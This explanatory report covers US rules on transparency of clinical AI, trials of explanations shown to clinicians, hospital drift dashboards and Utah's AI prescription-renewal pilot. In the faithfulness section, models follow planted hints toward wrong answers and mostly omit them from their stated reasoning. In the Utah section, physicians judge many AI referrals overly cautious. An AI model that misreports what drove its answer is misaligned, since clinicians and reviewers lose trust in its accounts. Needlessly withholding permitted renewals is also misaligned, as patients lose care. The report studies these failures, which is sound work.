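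ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. The rule keeps the audit-report criterion and the rest of the privacy and security group, but drops the model cards. It ends the source-attribute requirements for both predictive tools and rule-based alerts, as well as the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the source-attribute requirements were still in force as of 5 December. Some unrelated changes take effect on 1 January 2027 or later.

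The feedback requirement remains, still only for rule-based alerts.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and had not finalised some proposals that had concerned the association. In its statement, the association did not mention the model cards or the audit reports.

### What hospitals can do without the requirement

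Vendors may keep their model cards, since ONC has said that removing a criterion does not oblige anyone to remove the function. But a hospital that wants to rely on them will need a contract that requires them. Commenters warned that vendors might bring functions back as optional modules or premium features. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and that separate charges would make the prices easier to see. It doesn't expect savings to reach hospitals directly, because it assumes in its analysis that developers will invest them in new technology.

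To support later reviews, a good contract would cover more than HTI-1 did. It could require a dated description of each version, notice before every update, and the share of patients the model misses at the threshold the hospital uses. It could also require the vendor to keep old descriptions for as long as the hospital keeps the charts. A large health system may be able to negotiate all this, but small rural hospitals probably can't, and a federal minimum was most valuable to them.

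The National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, where they apply, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. An ONC leaflet for clinicians had said that information provided under the certification requirements could help them comply with federal rules against discrimination in decision-support tools. A hospital that still has to show it checked a model for bias may now have to press the vendor for details that vendors used to provide as standard.

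The rules on audit reports and model information could both change again. ONC has said that it will consider its approach to privacy and security certification in future rulemaking, so the audit-report criterion could still be changed or removed. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says the next proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of 2026. ONC may revisit AI oversight in that proposal, but it is unclear whether it will propose new transparency requirements.

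### The FDA's independent-review test

The FDA gives some developers a separate incentive to explain their models. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings FDA regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic devices.
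- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It enables those professionals to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

The last condition is the independent-review test. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, describes what a developer should provide to meet it. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, users and patients. It should also identify the inputs and explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed on and how well it performed in clinical validation. The clinician should also get the relevant information about the particular patient, including anything missing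 or unusual in the data.

Much of this overlaps with the source attributes, which partly supports ONC's point about duplication. But the overlap is incomplete, and the exemption is optional. A developer can instead accept regulation as a device, in which case different disclosure rules apply.

Information about the particular patient is the most useful part for a later review, because a source attribute can't supply it. Suppose a program suggests an antibiotic for a woman with a urinary infection. Her doctor could check the suggestion if the screen showed the guideline behind it, her laboratory result, her recorded allergies and a note that her kidney function hasn't been measured since March. The doctor could then see that the dose may be wrong and order a blood test first. A display showing only "recommended by a model with 91% accuracy" wouldn't let the doctor check the suggestion.

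The surgical ward's deterioration score would have trouble meeting the test even with a better screen. The FDA's view is that a clinician making a time-critical decision may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software that warns of an emergency generally remains a device. The nurse spent only a few seconds on the summary page, which is hardly enough time to check the reasoning behind a score.

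The January revision was more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The doctor's ability to check the basis for the recommendation matters more in these cases because the screen shows no alternative to compare.

The test concerns how a developer designs and describes the software. It does not require evidence that a particular clinician reviewed anything, and the exemption does not depend on saving what was on the screen. Trials are needed to determine whether displayed reasons lead to better decisions. If the woman with the infection later suffers kidney damage, the developer can show that its product normally displays the date of the last kidney test. The hospital could prove that the warning appeared for her, and that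 her doctor could have read it before prescribing, only if it had kept that display with the record of the decision.

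## Explanations shown to clinicians and what trials found

A developer that wants to pass the FDA's independent-review test has to show clinicians the basis for each recommendation, in the hope that they will catch the wrong ones. Researchers have found only modest evidence, across several experiments, that these explanations help clinicians do so.

### What the screen can show

Explanations come in five main forms. The examples in the table are invented.

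| Form | What the clinician might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of contributing factors | High lactate +25, low blood pressure +25 | Which patient the software compared this one with |
| Heat map | A red patch over the left lung on an X-ray | What the model detected there |
| Similar cases | Three earlier scans and their diagnoses | Which resemblance mattered |
| Cited sources | A guideline passage below a suggested antibiotic | Whether the passage influenced the suggestion |
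| Stated reasoning | Five steps from the symptoms to a diagnosis | Whether those steps produced the diagnosis |

Software makes the most common kind of heat map by calculating how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colouring the areas with the largest effect. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that this shows which part of the image affected the output, but not what in that part mattered. A red patch over the lung could come from pneumonia or from a monitor wire across the chest. Their own model compares parts of a fetal ultrasound scan with parts of scans from its training data, so its explanation is roughly that this fetus looks like an earlier one at 30 weeks.

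Radiologists seem to prefer explanations that resemble their own. In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 96% said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing out important features of the image. Only 33% wanted counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to differ for the model to change its answer.

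Clinicians can check cited sources without knowing anything about the model. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist answered questions much more accurately after reading passages that an AI system had retrieved from a reference site. However, this result comes from only one radiologist, and the passages could have helped even if the model had not used them.

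### One score with two correct explanations

A list of contributing factors looks like a set of measurements, but the numbers depend on how the software calculates them. The SHAP method, for example, divides the credit among the inputs using Shapley values. A made-up model with only two inputs shows how they work. It returns these risks:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
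| Normal lactate | 10% | 20% |
| High lactate | 20% | 60% |

The patient has both warning signs, so the model returns 60%. A reference patient with neither sign would get 10%, which leaves 50 percentage points to divide between the two signs. The method starts with the reference patient, adds the real patient's signs one at a time in every possible order, and averages each sign's effect across those orders.

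1. If high lactate comes first, the risk rises from 10% to 20%, so lactate gets 10 points. Low blood pressure then raises it from 20% to 60% and gets 40.
2. If low blood pressure comes first, it gets 10 points and lactate gets 40.

For lactate, the calculation is

½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 25

Blood pressure also gets 25 points, and the two add up to the 50 that needed explaining.

If the software instead uses a reference patient who already has high lactate, that patient's risk is 20%, so only 40 points remain to be explained. The two patients have the same lactate, so lactate gets 0 points in either order and low blood pressure gets all 40.

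Both explanations are mathematically correct for the same model, patient and score, but only the first would give a nurse a reason to think about lactate. In a dispute over a missed lactate result, the patient's lawyer could present the first list and the hospital could present the second.

Software often averages over a sample of reference patients. If half the sample had neither sign and the other half had high lactate, lactate would get 12.5 points and blood pressure 32.5. A vendor could therefore alter the explanation by choosing a different sample, without changing the model.

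The attribution also depends on the method. A simpler method removes one sign at a time and records how far the risk falls. Removing either sign lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, so each sign gets 40 points. Together they get 80, although the risk is only 50 points above the first reference. A viewer that stores an attribution therefore has to store the method and the reference with it. It should also show how old each input is, because stale lactate results affected scores in Bern.

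Readers can easily misinterpret even a well-labelled attribution. A normal lactate would lower this model's score by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, not by the 25 points attributed to lactate. The attribution also describes the model, not the illness, so it does not show that treating the patient's high lactate would help.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units a real case in which two explanation methods had produced different lists of three factors for the same patient. Both alerts were correct. The vital sign that triggered the ward's alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other.

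The clinicians did not consider this a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. That is sensible at the bedside, where a nurse can examine the patient. But every alert in the exercise was correct, and a review is more likely to concern an incorrect one, in which case reviewers would want to know which list the nurse had seen.

### The trial with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, December 2023) reported a trial of whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is systematically biased.

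The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Each participant read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Some predictions came from a sound model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations marked the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

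Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the sound model and its explanations than without AI, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023). The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 of those points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that this improvement was not statistically significant.

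In the trial, clinicians who saw explanations did little better against the biased model than those who didn't. This matters when someone later judges a clinician's decision. Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, and its heat map highlights the patient's shoulder. The trial suggests that many competent doctors would miss the error, so a saved heat map would prove only that the doctor had a chance to spot it. A hospital could still argue that the heat map was a clear warning and that the doctor should have rejected the diagnosis.

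The cases were short vignettes, and the participants could not examine a patient. Doctors might notice more on a real ward, or less if they were busy.

### What newer trials add

Showing radiologists a language model's stated reasoning worked better in one trial, although part of the benefit probably came from better diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

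Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also had slightly better advice.

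To separate these effects, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, and found that the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. Reading the reasoning plausibly helped, but this trial doesn't establish that it did.

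The reasoning also did not make radiologists less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of those that came with reasoning, about the same as for a plain diagnosis (25.0% when its brief explanation was correct and 30.6% when it was not). When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, they followed it much more often, 63.3% or 80.0% of the time. This is surprising because doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. But GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, so the comparison between formats is shaky.

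Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it further, to 14.3 days, but this second reduction was not significant.

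Individual results varied around that average, and some participants became less accurate when they saw explanations. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier prescribing study that found no link between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much it influenced them. A doctor's later statement that an explanation was persuasive is therefore uncertain evidence of its effect.

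Explanations also made participants slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. This added confidence is a poor basis for defending a decision if accuracy did not rise as much.

A trial with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans found a similar pattern. Predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this trial as one of the more reliable. It rates only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

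| Trial | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format | 77.6% correct | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| Clinicians estimating fetal age | Error of 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three trials, the prediction produced most of the improvement, and the further gain from an explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. The fetal-age and brain-scan trials introduced the explanation last, so some of that further gain could have come from practice.

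The format of an explanation seems to affect clinicians' mental effort and trust more than their diagnostic accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though decision trees took the least mental effort and doctors trusted highlighted text most. Accuracy did vary with the AI's reliability, from 95.5% when it was less reliable to 97.5% when it was more reliable. These scores left little room for improvement, and no group worked without an explanation, so the trial can't show whether having one helps.

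Clinicians' trust in AI recommendations also doesn't reliably predict whether they follow them. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues relied little on AI advice. A decision record should therefore note whether the clinician followed the recommendation.

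Some trials have been more encouraging. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found that clinicians sometimes relied too heavily on AI when an explanation was very reassuring or they were short of time. A hospital would need to test its display with its own staff before treating it as a safeguard.

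### Whether stated reasons match the answer

A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says this requires that the steps affect the answer and that nothing important is missing. The paper examined 1,000 recent papers on such traces, including 35 on medical AI. In 14 of the 35, the main method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

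If a model says it diagnosed a heart attack because of chest pain, researchers can test that explanation by deleting the chest pain from the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the supporting text from the question for each. When the researchers blacked out the quoted text for one reason at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

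This doesn't prove that the other 90% were made up. A doctor who has five good reasons to diagnose a heart attack would normally keep the diagnosis after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing reasons one at a time misses their combined effect.

In another experiment, they added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

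Something similar could happen in a clinic if a referral letter says "probable migraine" and the model adopts the suggestion, because its explanation might mention only the patient's symptoms. A reviewer could discover the letter's possible influence only if the hospital had kept everything the model received.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions. Each model cited clinical concepts to explain its answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's unusual facial features and heart defect. Removing the facial features did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did.

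The proportion was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. It may also be that questions with several clues pointing to the same answer are easier, and that removing one clue is less likely to change the answer. Under either explanation, a correct diagnosis is not evidence that the stated reasons produced it.

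Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of removing them. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama 3.1's reasoning still covered the acute form, and its answer stayed the same. Across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of such edits.

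Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable: two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning often failed to mention a detail that a careful reader would have noticed, so a reviewer can be given a trace that describes a slightly different patient from the one the doctor treated.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since surpassed, and most of Xu and colleagues' models were small. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that researchers still lack such tests for free-text answers about patients whose condition changes over time. The measured rate also depends on the test. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint about 39% of the time and another in which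 it did so 59% of the time. In the second study, an otherwise similar model without the same reasoning training did so 7% of the time, so training can help.

There are good arguments for keeping traces despite these results. On difficult problems, a model may need the written steps to reach its answer, which makes them more likely to be faithful. Bolla and colleagues' results suggest this, although only 23 of their questions counted as hard. A trace may also reveal a fault that nobody would find from the answer alone.

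A reasoning trace can help a doctor even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If the trace lists fluid around the lung as a finding, the radiologist can check the scan for it. This may be how reasoning helped the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial. A saved trace is good evidence of what the doctor read but much weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer.

### Reasons saved then and reasons generated later

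Bolla and colleagues also asked each model the same question ten times. The models usually gave the same answer but different reasons for it. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, gave consistent answers 96% of the time, but the average overlap between its lists of key concepts was only about 7%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined, so two lists of five that share one concept would score 1/9, or 11%. Some of the difference may be in wording, because the full reasoning texts were much more alike.

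Suppose a doctor asks a language model about a woman with a severe headache. The model suggests migraine, citing her age and history of migraines, but she turns out to have bleeding around the brain. Three months later, the hospital runs the same question again and gets the same answer, but this time the explanation mentions and dismisses her stiff neck, which can be a sign of such bleeding. A reviewer who mistook the new explanation for the original would conclude that the doctor had read about the stiff neck and ignored it.

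A Shapley attribution is easier to reproduce. The hospital can usually calculate the same numbers again if it has saved the model version, the inputs, the method and the reference patients, along with the sampling settings if the method uses random sampling. Even a perfect reproduction would only show what the software could have displayed that night, because the calculation doesn't record what was on the screen.

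An audit trail viewer should label every explanation with when the software created it and whether the clinician saw it. The text on the clinician's screen is the most important version to save. It may also be the only one a hospital can get, since Xu and colleagues could not obtain the underlying reasoning text from the commercial models they tested.

### Validation or explanation

If explanations do so little to prevent errors, a hospital might do better to rely on evidence that the model works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that thorough validation, including tests on data from other hospitals, achieves the aims of explanation more directly. They also warned that when a heat map highlights the right area, clinicians tend to assume that the model recognised the right thing there.

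The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. London thought they should judge a diagnostic model similarly, by how accurately it performs a well-defined task. Many treatments with convincing explanations have also turned out to be useless or harmful.

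Some recent advice to clinicians reflects the same view. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether researchers have studied it in similar patients, what happens when it is wrong and who is accountable. None of the seven asks for an explanation of an individual output.

The main reply is that a model can pass its tests for bad reasons. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients, in which closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such a model could do well on past data from the same hospital but fail if the pattern of visits changed. Testing at other hospitals might expose the problem, as Ghassemi and colleagues could answer, but an explanation could expose it sooner and show what to fix.

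Developers and governance committees are better placed than a doctor with one patient to use explanations to find a model's faults. They can look for odd predictors across thousands of cases, while the doctor has to recognise a problem from a single example. The checklist *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends using explanations to look for bias, but warns that the main factors behind a model's prediction may be the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. Even specialists can miss faults when they use explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal misleading correlations, and other work in which heat maps did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain.

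Validation also has to fit the decision. To defend a nurse's reliance on a low score, a hospital needs evidence of how often low scores are wrong, preferably in patients recovering from the same operation. If the hospital has good figures for similar patients and the nurse knew them, those figures justify the reliance much better than an explanation of the score does.

Explanations are more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a model gives a man low priority for a rehabilitation place, and the largest factor is a diagnosis of dementia. He has never had dementia; the diagnosis came from another patient's chart. He could find this error in the list of factors and challenge it, but he couldn't find it in a study showing that the model is right 90% of the time.

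A plain list of inputs would also reveal the mistake, but not how much it changed his score. The hospital could find that out by rerunning the saved version of the model without the dementia diagnosis. This would tell the man more than the original attribution did, because he would learn what score he should have had.

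## Oversight of many decisions at once

A hospital that relies on validation has to keep testing its models after installation, because patients, equipment and treatments change. Large health systems now have to do this for dozens of AI tools. The people responsible can't read every decision record, so they use dashboards that show how each tool performs across many patients.

### Replacing the spreadsheets

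Inova Health, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Inova used to track its tools in spreadsheets and collect ethics assessments in Word documents. Each performance report from vendors covered a single feature, so staff struggled to compare tools.

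Mount Sinai in New York, where MedLog's largest pilot took place, has more than 100 live uses of AI and developed about a third of them itself. Its assurance lab tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before clinicians use them. The lab then makes a recommendation to the governance team and monitors the tools once they are in use.

Both health systems have adopted Signal 1's commercial platform, which combines an inventory, approval workflows and performance monitoring. Depending on the tool, the platform might measure how accurately a model sorts patients into two categories, or whether a language model's text is complete and supported by the source material.

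A full dashboard would also cover incidents and drift (changes that can make a model less reliable over time). The table uses invented entries to show what the surgical ward's hospital might see.

| Panel | Entry for the deterioration model | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Version 4.1, on six wards | The tool's owner, who keeps the entry current |
| Approvals | Medical wards approved in March; surgical wards in June | Governance committee |
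| Performance | AUROC 0.82; 60% of deteriorating patients score 40 or more | Data science team |
| Drift | 30% of patients have a recent lactate result, down from 50% | Data science team and ward managers |
| Incidents | One collapse after a low score, under review | Patient safety team |

Much of the work behind such a screen is still manual. Inova's staff originally chose data connections and measures for each tool separately. Inova and Signal 1 have since developed standard sets of measures, which Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says cover about 95% of what is typically needed to monitor a tool. Staff add the rest, which may include the most important measure. For example, a standard set for a risk model would probably include the AUROC but might not include the age of each patient's last lactate result.

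Mount Sinai is testing whether the platform can match its existing checks with less staff time. The project was only six weeks old when the hospital's leaders spoke to TechTarget. Staff may still have to map a tool's workflow, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring. "We can't yet automate that full process", said Robbie Freeman, the chief digital transformation officer.

These accounts come from Signal 1 and two of its customers, one of which helped develop the product. They describe coverage and time saved but include no figures for faults caught or injuries prevented.

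### Detecting drift

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Dataset drift is a change in the data a model receives, as when enzyme results shifted after Clalit switched test kits. Concept drift is a change in how the data relate to outcomes. For example, a better treatment could greatly reduce the danger to patients with a blood result that was once ominous.

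One measure of dataset drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how patients are spread across categories now with how they were spread at the start. If *a* is a category's current share of patients and *e* is its original share, then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose half the ward's patients had a lactate result from the past 12 hours when the hospital installed the model, and only 30% do now. The two categories are patients with a recent result and patients without one:

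(0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) + (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) ≈ 0.17

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the PSI exceeds 0.1, retraining the model when the PSI exceeds 0.2, and reviewing the model if its AUROC falls by more than 5%. Their alerts have three levels: yellow for investigation, orange for recalibration and red for a return to the previous version. They advise each hospital to adjust the thresholds to its own patients and risk tolerance.

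A PSI of 0.17 gives the hospital a reason to find out why fewer patients have recent tests, though it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. The hospital can calculate the PSI immediately, but it has to wait for patients' outcomes to calculate an AUROC. Those outcomes can be misleading. If a high score leads a nurse to call a doctor, and early treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, the dashboard may count the score as a false alarm.

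The hospital should keep a record of each of these alerts, who read it and what they decided, because that history could matter in a later dispute. If the dashboard had shown a yellow alert three weeks before the man on the surgical ward collapsed, and nobody had investigated, this would be a serious problem for the committee that let the model keep running.

### When the average hides the patient

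Dashboard figures are much weaker evidence about a decision for one patient than about a tool's overall performance. A tool could be right in 95% of 10,000 cases but only 70% of the time for a group of 400 patients that includes the one whose case is disputed.

| Patients | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's group | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 9,220 | 380 | 96% |
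| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The group accounts for 4% of the cases and 24% of the errors. Even if the tool were wrong about all 400 of these patients, its overall accuracy would still be 92%. The 95% is therefore very weak evidence for a hospital to cite in defending its reliance on the tool for patients like this one.

Accuracy can also make a useless tool look good. On the surgical ward, 3% of patients deteriorate, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 97% accurate.

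Breaking the figures down by group helps, but results for small groups are unreliable. If the tool was right for 14 of 20 patients, its accuracy would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. If it was right for 280 of 400, its accuracy would also be 70%, but the interval would run from 65% to 74%. Users couldn't see this difference on a dashboard that showed only the accuracy.

It can also be unclear which group is relevant. The man who collapsed was 67, was recovering from bowel surgery and had no recent lactate result, and the model may perform differently for each of those groups. After an injury, the lawyers for the hospital and the family could each choose the group whose performance figure most helps their client. If the committee chose the groups before installing the model, neither side could tailor them to the case.

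### From the dashboard to one record

When a summary figure looks wrong, someone needs to open the cases behind it. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) propose a record that links summary figures to individual cases by storing measures of bias with model versions and an audit trail for each decision. They tested the approach on 1,000 synthetic patients, using two models that predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days.

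The simpler model, a logistic regression, had a gap of 25.6 percentage points between men and women in the share of readmitted patients it identified. The more complex model, a random forest, had a gap of 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A model that is easy to explain can still treat groups unequally. But the difference arose because Alu and colleagues made men less likely to be readmitted in the synthetic data, so it is debatable how much of the gap is bias. The simulation also doesn't show how well the record would work in a hospital.

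A MedLog record can already hold a run's identifier, the model version, the alarm threshold and later outcomes. To connect a dashboard to individual decisions, a hospital would also need to record which outcome the dashboard counted and which groups the patient belonged to at the time of each run, because patients move wards and staff correct charts.

Reviewers would also need to go from a record to the dashboard. Someone investigating the score of 12 should be able to see the model's figures and any open alerts as they stood at 02:10 that night. The current dashboard includes later cases, possibly the man's own collapse, so the hospital would need dated copies of the dashboard, as it does of the model card, or a way to recalculate the figures for any past date.

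Most committee members don't need patients' names to oversee a model, so the link could open named records only for authorised reviewers.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Group figures matter even more when no clinician makes the individual decisions. Utah has been testing a way to move towards this with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. They signed an agreement in October 2025, and the pilot began in January 2026. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months.

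Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients renewing a prescription verify their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It either approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician. It may not prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

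The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a phase two in which the company checks 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a review of every case. About seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, so the published results come from a system in which a physician approved every renewal.

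The original rule had the same weakness as any overall average. The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, so 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule so that each group of medications needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and state approval before it can move to phase two. The state also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

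Phase three would leave most decisions unreviewed. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 30 of them are mistakes. A random 5% sample would contain one or two mistakes on average, and none in about one month in five. If someone disputed one renewal, there would be at least a 90% chance that the monthly sample had not included it, so the log would be the main evidence.

#### What Doctronic must log and report

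The agreement calls for Doctronic to log "every decision point" and make the log available for review. It doesn't list the fields the log should contain or set a retention period. It also exempts the AI from a Utah telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients. The agreement doesn't promise patients access to the log, though they may have other ways to obtain it because federal and privacy laws still apply.

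Suppose the AI renews a woman's blood pressure tablets and she later goes into hospital with kidney failure. A reviewer would need to see what the AI asked, what she answered, what the prescription check found and which rule the AI applied. The renewal might be defensible if she said her last kidney test was normal, but if the AI never asked about the test, the fault may lie in the protocol, and the people who approved it should have to justify it.

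Every renewal carries a physician's name, but in phase three that physician might never have seen the case, so the name would not show who made the decision. The state's Q&A describes licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". But under the agreement, the licensing division won't enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, though patients can still sue. An audit trail viewer should show whether the physician reviewed the renewal or was only the named prescriber.

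Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and denials, physician agreement rates, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". If the woman's hospital never told Doctronic about her kidney failure, her case could be missing from the report. The state says it verifies the key figures itself.

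#### Results so far

For every 1,000 requests in the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal for 720 and referred 280 to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with about 655 of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 65. They considered about 87 of the referrals overly cautious.

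A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure is generous because a second review limited to disagreements can only raise the agreement rate.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had not asked about a recent hospital stay, the physicians might not have known about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to the patient's existing health record, which could expose such gaps. The state has also begun an independent review of the results.

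About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

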